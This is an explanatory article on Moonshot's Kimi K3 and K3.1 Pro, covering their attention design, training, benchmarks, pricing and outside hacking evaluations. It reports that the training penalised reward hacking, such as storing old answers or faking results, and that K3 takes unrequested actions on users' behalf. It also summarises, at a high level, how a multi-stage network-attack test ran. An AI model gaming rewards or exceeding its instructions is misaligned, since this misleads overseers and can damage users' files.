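In ordinary attention, the key-value cache holds a key and a value for every earlier token. The key determines which later queries match the token, and the value is the information those queries get back. Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, doesn't keep the separate keys and values. Each attention head has one table of 128 by 128 numbers, called its state, and updates it with every token:

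$$S_t=\left(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right)\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t v_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_t^{\top}q_t$$

Here $S_{t-1}$ is the state before token $t$, and $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the token's key, value and query. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, and $o_t$ is the head's output. The model calculates $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ afresh for each token. The update has three steps:

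1. Forgetting. $\alpha_t$ contains 128 numbers between 0 and 1, and each row of the state shrinks by its own number.
2. Correcting. The head looks up what the faded state returns for the new key and removes a share $\beta_t$ of it.
3. Writing. The head stores the new value under that key, also with strength $\beta_t$.

Suppose a program sets a variable to 10 and later to 20, and both lines produce the same key. The simplest fixed-size methods add the entries, so a later query would get 30. In KDA, the old entry might have faded to 9. If $\beta_t$ is 1, the head removes the 9 and writes 20, so the query gets 20. If $\beta_t$ is 0.5, the head moves the entry halfway from 9 to 20, so the query gets 14.5.

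The correcting step came from an earlier method, DeltaNet, and a later version added a single rate of forgetting for the whole state. Moonshot's KDA gives each row its own rate, so a head can keep some information through a whole document and lose the rest within a few tokens. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the newsletter codepointer, *Kimi Linear* compared the two versions on small exercises, such as reversing a sequence or recalling the value paired with one of many keys. KDA matched or beat the single-rate version at every length, and on those two exercises it reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps.

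In Kimi Linear, a row could lose practically everything in one step, but Moonshot designed K3 so that a row always keeps at least 0.67%. It added this limit to speed up processing. AI chips are fastest when they multiply whole matrices, so Moonshot's software processes 16 tokens together, which involves dividing by the fraction of a row that remains after the block. Without the limit, that fraction could be so close to zero that the result overflowed the chip's 16-bit number format. Kimi Linear avoided this with a slow calculation for some pairs of tokens, which K3 no longer needs. Moonshot reported that on Nvidia's H20 chips, the new software processed prompts 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as the standard open-source version.

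### The cache at a million tokens

K3 uses KDA in 69 of its 93 layers. Each of these layers has 96 heads, each with a state of 16,384 numbers. At two bytes per number, the states take up about 3 megabytes per layer. Including some small additional stores, codepointer calculates a total of about 232 megabytes for all 69 layers, whether the text has ten tokens or a million.

The other 24 layers use multi-head latent attention, a compressed form of ordinary attention that Moonshot adopted from DeepSeek for K2. Each layer stores 576 numbers per token, so its cache still grows with the length of the text. The table compares how much memory one conversation filling K3's window of 1,048,576 tokens would need with different kinds of attention in the model's 93 layers.

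| Attention in the 93 layers | Cache for one full conversation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention throughout | 4.8 terabytes |
| Latent attention throughout | 112 gigabytes |
| K3's mixture | 29 gigabytes |

Compared with using latent attention in every layer, as K2 did, KDA cuts the cache to about a quarter. The 24 layers without KDA account for almost all the remaining memory. In conversations shorter than about 2,900 tokens, however, K3's fixed states take up more memory than the latent attention they replaced.

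KDA also saves computation, because each new token takes the same amount of work in those 69 layers no matter how much text came before it. In the other 24 layers, the model still compares each token with every earlier one.

### Why 24 layers keep full attention

A state of fixed size can't store a million tokens exactly. Each key is a list of 128 numbers, and at most 128 such lists can be completely distinct, meaning at right angles to one another. When a text has more than 128 keys, some of them must overlap, and a lookup returns a mixture of several values. Forgetting and correcting help the model choose what to lose, but they can't prevent the loss. That would be a serious weakness in an agent that needed the exact wording of an error message from half a million tokens earlier.

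Moonshot therefore kept full attention in every fourth layer and the last one. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) notes that Kimi Linear had the same pattern, with full attention in 7 of its 27 layers.

These layers don't encode token positions. KDA's fading already weights recent text more heavily, which gives the model information about order. In Transformer-XL, Dai and Yang had to build distance into the attention formula. Moonshot had to readjust K2's position codes to lengthen its context window. Leaving the codes out of K3 made its window easier to lengthen.

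Moonshot tested the long window on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. K3 scored 91.2 when the harness condensed its history after 300,000 tokens and 90.4 when the history could grow to a million. The small difference suggests K3 handles long, uncondensed histories well, although many searches may have ended far short of a million tokens.

### Attention Residuals

KDA carries information along the text. Attention Residuals carry it up through the layers. In a conventional transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer receives that total:

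$$h_l=v_0+v_1+\dots+v_{l-1}$$

where $v_0$ is the token's initial list of numbers and $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$. Every earlier layer has the same weight. The total tends to grow with depth, so any one layer's share of it shrinks, a problem Moonshot's researchers call dilution. It matters more in a model with 93 layers than in one with 61.

With Attention Residuals, each layer instead receives a weighted average of the earlier outputs, and the model learns the weights:

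$$h_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}a_{l,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{l,i}=\frac{\exp\left(w_l^{\top}\,\mathrm{Norm}(v_i)\right)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\left(w_l^{\top}\,\mathrm{Norm}(v_j)\right)}$$

Here $w_l$ is a list of parameters belonging to layer $l$, and Norm rescales each output so that it doesn't get a high weight just because it is large. If three earlier outputs score 2, 0 and 0, they get weights of 79%, 11% and 11%. The scores depend on the outputs as well as on $w_l$, so a layer can use different sources for different tokens. According to *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), $w_l$ starts at zero, so all the weights are equal at first. Training gradually makes them differ.

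Keeping the output of every layer would take a lot of memory, so K3 groups its layers into eight blocks of up to 12 and adds up the outputs within each block. Each layer can then draw on at most nine sources: the token's initial numbers, the totals from finished blocks and the running total from the current one.

Moonshot reported that a model with Attention Residuals did as well as a conventional one trained with 1.25 times as much computation. Researchers usually get such a figure by training models of several sizes, drawing a curve of error against computation for the conventional design, and reading off how much computation that design would need to match the new one. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) describes such a comparison at four sizes. According to Raschka, the method adds about 4% overhead to training K3 and 2% to running it. If the saving holds at K3's size, it is much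 larger than this overhead.

Other teams have adopted and modified the method. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses Attention Residuals with blocks of eight layers. The model keeps a learned scale in the normalising step because the scale improved performance in its developers' experiments. *Delta Attention Residuals* reconsiders what each layer should choose among.

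### 896 experts in a layer

Nearly all of K3's parameters are in its experts. Every one of its 93 layers except one has 896 experts, and a router picks 16 of them for each token. Two shared experts also process every token, so the other experts don't each need to learn the same common operations.

Doubling the number of chosen experts from K2's eight to sixteen would normally have doubled the traffic between chips, because the experts are spread across many chips and each token's numbers must be sent to every expert the router picks. Moonshot avoided this with LatentMoE, a technique Nvidia proposed in January 2026. K3 compresses each token's 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending them and expands the combined result afterwards. Its sixteen experts therefore receive 57,344 numbers per token in total, the same number as K2's eight received without compression. K3 still has more traffic overall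 because it has more layers.

K3 activates a smaller fraction of its experts per token than K2, 1.8% compared with 2.1%, but a larger share of its parameters. The dimensions on its Hugging Face model card imply that the routed experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses about 49 billion. The larger share comes from another 55 billion or so active parameters, mainly in the attention layers and shared experts, which every token passes through. K3 therefore does about 3.2 times as much arithmetic per token as K2, with 2.7 times as many parameters.

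### Quantile Balancing and Per-Head Muon

Routers tend to overuse a few experts. An expert that receives many tokens early gets more training, which makes the router more likely to choose it again, while others receive almost none and stop learning. Uneven use also wastes time, because chips whose experts have few tokens to process have to wait for those whose experts have many.

DeepSeek's remedy, which many developers use, adds a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every batch, the training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones by a fixed amount. The amount is the same whether an expert has 1% too many tokens or ten times too many. With 896 experts, a small adjustment corrects the imbalance too slowly and a large one overshoots.

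Quantile Balancing calculates the bias directly. For each token, the program finds the score an expert needs to be among the chosen 16. It then subtracts this cutoff from the expert's own score to get a margin. If each expert should receive $q$ tokens, the new bias is

$$b_j=-\left(\text{the }(q+1)\text{th largest margin of expert } j\right)$$

Suppose an expert should receive two tokens and has margins of 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and −0.10. Three margins are above zero, so it would receive three tokens. Setting its bias to −0.05, the negative of the third largest margin, leaves only the first two above zero. For an underused expert with margins of 0.10, −0.05 and −0.20, the bias would be 0.20, and it would also receive two tokens. In practice the result is approximate, because the program applies the biases to the next batch and all the cutoffs move when the biases change.

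Some imbalance therefore remains within each batch. Moonshot's communication software, MoonEP, copies busy experts to chips with spare room so that every chip handles exactly the same number of token assignments. codepointer reports that Moonshot proved this is always possible with a limited number of copies.

Per-Head Muon modifies Muon, the optimizer Moonshot used for K2. Muon makes the different directions in a matrix update about equally strong. The matrix that produces the queries for an attention layer is made up of 96 smaller matrices, one for each head. When Muon treats them as a single matrix, what one head learns affects the size of another's update. Per-Head Muon, used in K3, processes each head's matrix separately. This also takes less arithmetic, because the work grows faster than the size of the matrix.

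Moonshot took another precaution to keep numbers from growing too large. Each expert's calculation includes a smooth limit that keeps every number in its inner layer between −100 and 100.

### What the 2.5-fold gain measures

Moonshot says K3 improved "overall scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times over K2. This means that a model built with K3's design and training methods needs about 40% as much training computation as one built with K2's to reach the same validation loss, which is the error in predicting text the model has not trained on. The figure comes from comparing two fitted curves, one for each set of methods, that relate computation to loss.

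The gain comes from the new architecture, better data and changes in training combined, and Moonshot doesn't say how much each contributed. If the 1.25-fold gain from Attention Residuals carried over in full and multiplied with the other gains, the other changes would account for a factor of two, but improvements often overlap.

In its statement of 27 July, Moonshot loosely paraphrased the result as 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of computation, and The Decoder repeated the claim. Lower loss usually goes with better performance, but a model with 2.5 times the efficiency doesn't solve 2.5 times as many problems. The figure also doesn't measure what K3 costs to run. Moonshot used the greater efficiency to build a much larger model, so K3 was not cheaper to train than K2.

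### Pretraining on text and images

Moonshot trained K3 first on passages of 8,000 tokens, then 64,000, and only late in training on 256,000 and finally a million. Training mostly on short passages saves computation, because the 24 layers with full attention need so much of it at long lengths. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (Xu Youyang, 2026) reports that Moonshot also created tasks for the last stage that required the model to find things in a million tokens.

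Because K3 was a new model, Moonshot could mix images into its training early, which had worked better in the company's experiments for K2.5. Moonshot also trained a new visual encoder, MoonViT-V2, from scratch. The previous encoder had started from SigLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and in tests this caused repeated spikes in the size of the training updates. The new encoder was trained only through K3's next-token prediction. It did as well as the previous one on visual tests, and its training didn't have the spikes.

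### Reinforcement learning for agents

After pretraining, Moonshot fine-tuned K3 on examples and then used reinforcement learning to train nine versions of it, one for each combination of three fields (general tasks, agent work and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. Each problem had a token budget, and an attempt that exceeded it received a reward of −1. Moonshot started with the largest budgets and reduced them to produce the lower-effort versions.

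It then combined the nine into one model. A student model attempted tasks itself, and the version that specialised in that field and level of effort acted as its teacher. For each token $y$ the student wrote, the reward was

$$r=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y)}$$

within a fixed limit. If the teacher would have given a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gave it 0.1, the reward is about 1.4, and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher's probability was 0.05, the reward is about −0.7. This is a form of distillation, but the student learns from scores on its own text instead of copying the teacher's. It therefore gets practice in recovering from the kinds of mistake it actually makes.

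To train the model as an agent, Moonshot ran each attempt at a task in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where the model could install programs, change files and run tests without damaging anything else. It created 51,219,741 sandboxes during training and evaluation, from about 1.5 million starting set-ups. A sandbox could spend up to 98% of its time waiting for the model's next instruction. Moonshot and its partners developed a system called AgentENV to run the sandboxes. It saves a waiting sandbox, frees its processor and memory, and can restore it in 49 milliseconds. It can also copy a sandbox so that a program can check the agent's work without altering the original.

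Moonshot varied the harness during this training, using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as well as its own Kimi Code, so that K3 would not depend on one set of tools. K3 later scored 72.9 in Kimi Code and 73.7 in Claude Code on Moonshot's own coding test, which suggests that the approach worked.

The designers also assumed that the model would try to cheat. In tasks that rewarded faster programs, they penalised it for storing old answers or reducing numerical precision. They gave no reward for a web project that failed to build or only imitated the requested result.

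### An early K3 worked on its own software

Late in K3's development, an early version of the model handled most of the team's work on kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as attention on a graphics chip. Engineers can spend weeks making a kernel faster, and Moonshot's new forms of attention did not yet have well-optimised kernels. The task also suits an agent, because a computer can check whether a new kernel gives the right result and measure how long it takes.

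In one Moonshot AI case study, K3 cut the running time of an Attention Residuals kernel from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds. The company has not explained how it measured "the majority" of the work or how much time the model saved its engineers. The claim covers only one part of building K3, since people designed the architecture and Moonshot doesn't credit the model with any of the ideas behind it.

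Moonshot's launch post includes more ambitious demonstrations. In 48 hours, K3 designed a chip to run a tiny language model with the same architecture as its own. Nobody has manufactured the chip, but in simulation it produced over 8,700 tokens a second. K3 also wrote a compiler that translates code into instructions for graphics chips. The compiler matched or beat Triton, a widely used alternative, on the supported tests. Moonshot selected these successes and doesn't say how many other attempts failed.

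### What Moonshot has not disclosed

The 47-page technical report leaves out the figures that would show what K3 cost. As Tencent Technology's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* (2026) points out, Moonshot has not revealed the number or type of chips it used for the main pretraining run, how long they ran or how many tokens the model was trained on. Tencent Technology guesses that the company had several thousand chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation or the equivalent, but few or none of the newer linked systems that American laboratories use. Moonshot says only that its computing power was "not ample".

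Any estimate of the computation used to train K3 is therefore uncertain. A rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives about $6\times10^{23}$ operations for each trillion tokens, compared with $2\times10^{23}$ for K2. If K3 was trained on the same 15.5 trillion tokens as K2, its pretraining took a little over three times as much computation. It may well have been trained on more, and this estimate excludes reinforcement learning and all the experiments.

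Moonshot has not released the training data, the models that scored K3's answers during reinforcement learning, or the complete training software. Outsiders can check the architecture in the files they download, but they would have to train their own models to check the 2.5-fold gain.

### The launch, the weights and the price

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 in its chatbot, Kimi Work, Kimi Code and its service for developers. The model always reasons before it answers. At launch it ran only at maximum effort, with lower-effort settings planned. The largest Chinese models until then, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and one from the delivery company Meituan, had 1.6 trillion parameters each, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). Within days of K3's launch, Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion.

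At launch, Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July, and it published them on the evening of the 27th. It released the technical report, MoonEP and AgentENV at the same time. It had already released FlashKDA, its fast software for KDA, in April. The three programs have a permissive MIT licence, while the weights have their own conditions.

Moonshot charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input, which matters a great deal for agents because they send their growing history back to the model at every step. In coding, over 90% of the input came from the cache, which lowered the average price of a million input tokens from $3 to about $0.57.

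KDA made this reuse harder. An ordinary cache has an entry for each token, so a server can return to any earlier point in the text. KDA overwrites its state with each token, so the earlier versions are lost. Moonshot's servers therefore save copies of the state at intervals and resume from the latest copy that matches the new request. If a programmer's history has 400,000 tokens and the next message adds 4,000, the server ideally processes only the 4,000 new tokens.

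### Moonshot's own scores

The model card compares K3 with five other models on tests of reasoning, coding, agent work and vision. The table shows a selection of the results. SWE-Marathon and FrontierSWE consist of long programming jobs, OfficeQA Pro contains questions about scanned documents, OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model uses a computer's screen and mouse, and CritPt contains research-level physics problems. The Humanity's Last Exam scores are for the version with tools.

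| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| SWE-Marathon | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| BrowseComp | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 | — |
| OfficeQA Pro | 63.3 | 69.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 41.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 | — |
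| GPQA Diamond | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56.0 | 63.0 | 58.0 | 57.9 | — |
| CritPt | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 | 20.9 |

K3 is clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model Moonshot compared it with. Against the American models, it is weakest on difficult science. Its lead on SWE-Marathon is less certain because a fallback took over from Claude Fable 5 on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered Fable 5's score, and because Moonshot had adjusted the test to run on its own H20 chips.

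Moonshot admits that K3's overall performance "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Moonshot's own results, excluding vision tests, K3 lost to Fable 5 on 20 of the 33 tests for which both have scores, but beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 of 34. Many of the differences are under two points. Moonshot also writes of "a noticeable gap in user experience" with both models, so it may have based its judgment partly on everyday use, which the benchmarks measure poorly.

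The company was less careful when it said K3 "consistently" outperformed the remaining models. Claude Opus 4.8 beat K3 on Humanity's Last Exam and narrowly on OfficeQA Pro, and GPT-5.5 beat it on CritPt by almost four points.

Besides the gap in user experience, Moonshot's launch post lists two limitations:

- K3 depends on seeing its earlier reasoning. Moonshot trained it with the full record of its previous thoughts, and its answers can become very unstable if a harness leaves them out or a user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session.
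- It can be too ready to act. Because Moonshot trained it mainly on long, difficult tasks, K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an unclear instruction. Moonshot advises developers to set explicit limits.

The second is a safety problem as well as an annoyance, because an agent with access to a company's files can do serious damage by guessing what someone wanted. Moonshot's advice leaves it to developers to prevent this.

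Moonshot also tested K3's hacking ability. The model found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software but had trouble turning flaws into complete attacks. On tasks that required taking full control of a computer through the core of its operating system, it failed 75% of the time.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 99 days after K3, and released its weights on 4 November. Most of the improvement came from further reinforcement learning, without new pretraining. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

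Raschka found that K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 KDA layers but makes one important change to the architecture, replacing full attention in the other 24 layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In these 24 layers, a small learned component called an indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens that seem relevant, and the model attends only to those. At the end of a million-token text, that is about one token in 500.

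This reduces the largest computation that KDA had left in place, comparing every token with all the earlier ones in 24 layers. It doesn't shrink the cache, because the model may need a token at the next step that the indexer skips now, so it has to keep them all. It also adds a risk. Moonshot had kept those layers so that K3 could retrieve exact details from far back, but K3.1 Pro can retrieve a detail through them only if the indexer selects the right token.

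Moonshot cut the price by a third, to $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Huxiu calculated in *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) that a million of each still cost 16 times as much as with the latest Flash models from DeepSeek (at off-peak rates) and MiniMax, which both companies designed to be fast and cheap. Some users complained that a single 3D-modelling task used up their whole allowance. Huxiu also reported that Moonshot was developing its own Flash model and planned to make its next flagship larger than K3.

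Moonshot said it had also reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by cutting hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This could limit what the new model adds to an attacker's abilities, but K3's weights had been available since July, and Moonshot can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

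## What outside testers found in Kimi K3

In independent tests, K3 came close to the best American models at office work and web design but was far behind them at hacking. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned within hours of the launch that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might make the model look more reliable than it was.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 points on its general index, which then combined nine tests. That was 13 more than K2.6 scored on the same version of the index and six more than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model. An article in the newsletter The Batch, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, lists only two models above K3, Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. Moonshot had named the same two models in its launch post.

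Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so its results are a check on Moonshot's. On the science test GPQA Diamond, both reported 93.5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Artificial Analysis measured 85.0%, about three points below Moonshot's figure. Moonshot's numbers for K3 have been closer to outside results than its numbers for K2 Thinking, which scored 15 points lower on software repair in CAISI's testing than in Moonshot's.

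K3 answered more factual questions correctly than K2.6, but it also gave slightly more wrong answers. On the firm's test of factual knowledge, K3 answered 46% of questions correctly, compared with 33% for K2.6. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 51% of the time, up from 39%. Out of 100 questions, K3 would therefore get about 28 wrong and decline 26, while K2.6 would get 26 wrong and decline 41.

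### Office work

GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis had also used for K2.6, covers fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Its ratings work like those in chess. A model rated $d$ points above another should win this share of comparisons:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

K3's rating was 1668, so it should lose to Claude Fable 5 (1760) about 63% of the time and beat Claude Opus 4.8 (1600) about 60% of the time. K3 came first on AutomationBench-AA, a test of automating work across business software, although it completed only 53% of the tasks.

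AA-Briefcase is a stronger test, because Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks private and Moonshot could not have trained on them. In each task, a model works on a long project with thousands of files and has to produce work such as spreadsheets and presentations. Artificial Analysis rated K3 at 1543, just behind Claude Fable 5 (1574) and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (1501) and Claude Opus 4.8 (1347). K2.6 was rated 816. K3's analysis was about as good as Fable 5's, but its presentation rating was 189 points below GPT-5.6 Sol's.

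K3 averaged 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. It went back and forth with its tools 83 times per task, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It cost $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8's tokens were much more expensive.

### What K3 cost to use

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy paper, compares the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis index with different models.

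| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per second | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | 32.9 | $2,437 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | 73.4 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | 68.7 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | 57.6 | $3,753 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | 52.0 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 176.8 | $712 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the tests with K3 saved only 29%. K3 used about 130 million output tokens across the index, compared with 63 million for the median model. The saving is even smaller in Artificial Analysis' average cost per task, which was $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two measures differ because the average weights each test as the index does, while the total cost depends more on the tests that use the most tokens.

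Moonshot therefore did not undercut American prices as drastically as DeepSeek had with R1. Taboga calls K3 "a near-frontier model priced like one". Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2 were better choices for customers who wanted a cheap model and could accept somewhat lower scores, and they were also faster. K3's speed depends partly on Moonshot's own servers, so other companies could try to run the model faster once they had the weights.

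### Arena's votes on web pages

K3's best-known first place was in front-end coding on Arena. A developer asks for a web page, such as one for hotel bookings, and two models each build it. The developer tries both pages without knowing which model made which, then votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings. CFi.CN's *Kimi K3登顶前端开发榜 AI大模型竞争转向场景落地* (2026) reported a rating of 1679 for K3, 48 points ahead of the runner-up. Under the usual rating formula, that lead means K3 would win about 57% of votes between the two. According to the article in The Batch, the score was preliminary, and K3 led in six of seven kinds of front-end work.

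This is good evidence that developers liked K3's pages. The developers wrote their own requests, so Moonshot could not prepare for a fixed list of questions, and they could not favour a famous name. They could also see whether a page looked right and its menus opened. But few voters will read the code closely, so their votes are weak evidence of whether another programmer could maintain it or whether it would protect customers' data. Building a small new page is also much easier than changing a large existing program.

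A later test, FrontierCode 2.0, comes closer to those questions because it measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's change. In October, Artificial Analysis found that the best open-weight model on the test was DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, with 28%, so even K3.1 Pro scored no higher. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%.

K3 did less well in Arena's other rankings. It came fourth for agent work in July, and the Chinese technology site ITHome reported that it entered the top ten of the overall ranking in its first week. By mid-October it was 16th. Yang Liang (2026), in *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*, gives its rating as 1488, compared with 1525 for the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The gap is small enough that K3 would still win about 45% of votes between the two. Yang Liang also notes that these votes measure users' preferences rather than absolute ability.

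### The British and American hacking tests

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested K3 together and published the results on 23 July, before Moonshot released the weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers two tests.

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model tries to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. The model gets credit for each stage it completes, starting with reaching the faulty code and making it crash. Harder stages include reading and changing memory and redirecting what the program does next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which means an attacker can run any code they choose on the target.

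The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps. According to the trade site TechInformed, the model explores the network, breaks into a web application, steals passwords, moves between machines and finally takes data out. The institutes estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. They gave K3 ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

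| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones, out of 10 | 1 | — | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench score for the American models. K3 was the best open-weight model on both tests, but scored closer to GLM-5.2 than to the American models. The average of 17 steps overstates K3's progress, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

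The one complete run is still important. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Ten attempts are too few to show how often it would succeed, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulation was also easier to attack than a real company in some ways, because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route its designers had deliberately left open.

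K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during the tests. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. This makes the comparison of ability fair, but ordinary customers can't use the American models without safeguards. An attacker might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses, though the institutes did not compare the models that way.

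The security company Irregular tested a copy of K3 that it hosted itself. Its paper *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of attacks with many stages. No publicly evaluated model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so early in 2026. K3 solved no tasks in FrontierCyber, which requires new research on real targets.

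Irregular's dates suggest that K3 was about half a year behind on multi-stage attacks. Britain's AISI had earlier estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months in 2025, The Decoder reports. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3 did not achieve code execution even once, which suggests that it had not matched those jumps, at least in exploit development.

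Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe the remaining gap as "real but narrowing". They point out that CAISI's estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is very uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The institutes had run only selected tests because of how they had to host the model.

### Why K3 looks close on some tests and far behind on others

The scoring explains part of the gap. K3 came second on AA-Briefcase while meeting only 51% of the graders' criteria, because its rivals' work had faults too. A report with a few errors can still be better than a rival's, but a single error usually stops an exploit from working, which is why K3 could make progress on many flaws without once achieving code execution. Scoring doesn't explain the whole gap, since ExploitBench gives partial credit and K3 still earned less than half as much as the leading models.

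A general index can also hide differences between strong models. If several models score over 90% on one of its tests, that test brings their totals closer together. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond in September for this reason, and gave more weight to private questions to prevent gaming. On 27 October it rebuilt the index with harder tests, 60% of them using private questions or answers. K3.1 Pro went from three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, to 12 behind, though neither model had changed. The July index may well have also made K3 look closer to the leading models than it was.

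K3's second place on AA-Briefcase is evidence against the general explanation that Moonshot trained its models on the public tests, but one result is suspicious. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 52% on Humanity's Last Exam and Opus 5.5 scored 61%. On a refined selection of 1,000 questions from the exam, K3.1 Pro fell to 37% while Opus rose to 68%. The new selection may have suited Opus better, or K3.1 Pro may have learned answers to some of the questions that were left out. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

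An American official had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to improve K3, and The Decoder suggests that this could explain K3's hacking results. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so Claude's answers would include plenty of programming and office work but little on exploits. A model trained on them could come close to Claude on ordinary tests but fall far behind it on ExploitBench.

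The results fit this idea, but they would look much the same if Moonshot had given K3 less practice at hacking. K3 also trailed on difficult physics, which filters against hacking would not block. Franzen reports that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 64% on Artificial Analysis' index of cybersecurity tests, up from 41% for K3 three months earlier. If a shortage of Claude's answers had held K3 back, Moonshot seems to have overcome it quickly.

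Irregular's simpler explanation is that K3 has most of the basic security knowledge it needs but is less reliable than the best closed models over long operations, especially at recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a finished attack. K3's single complete run of The Last Ones fits this explanation well. Its failure on all 41 code execution tasks fits less well, because a model that only lacked consistency should have succeeded at least occasionally.

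### Where K3 and K3.1 Pro stand in late 2026

K3 is now old by industry standards, and Artificial Analysis recommends K3.1 Pro instead. The table shows both models' scores on successive versions of the firm's index. Scores are comparable only within a version, and K3's fell from 57 to 44 because the tests got harder.

| Index | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 57 | — | Claude Fable 5, 60 |
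| Version 4.3, October | 44 | 55 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| Version 5, late October | — | 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| Version 5, November | — | 46 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 |

The only overall score for K3 on version 5 is 17, at its low-effort setting, which doesn't show how it would do at full effort. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the leader's score as 65, which is 19 points ahead of K3.1 Pro. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still gave the gap as 11 or 12 points on 4 December, which was correct only until Fable 5.2 came out.

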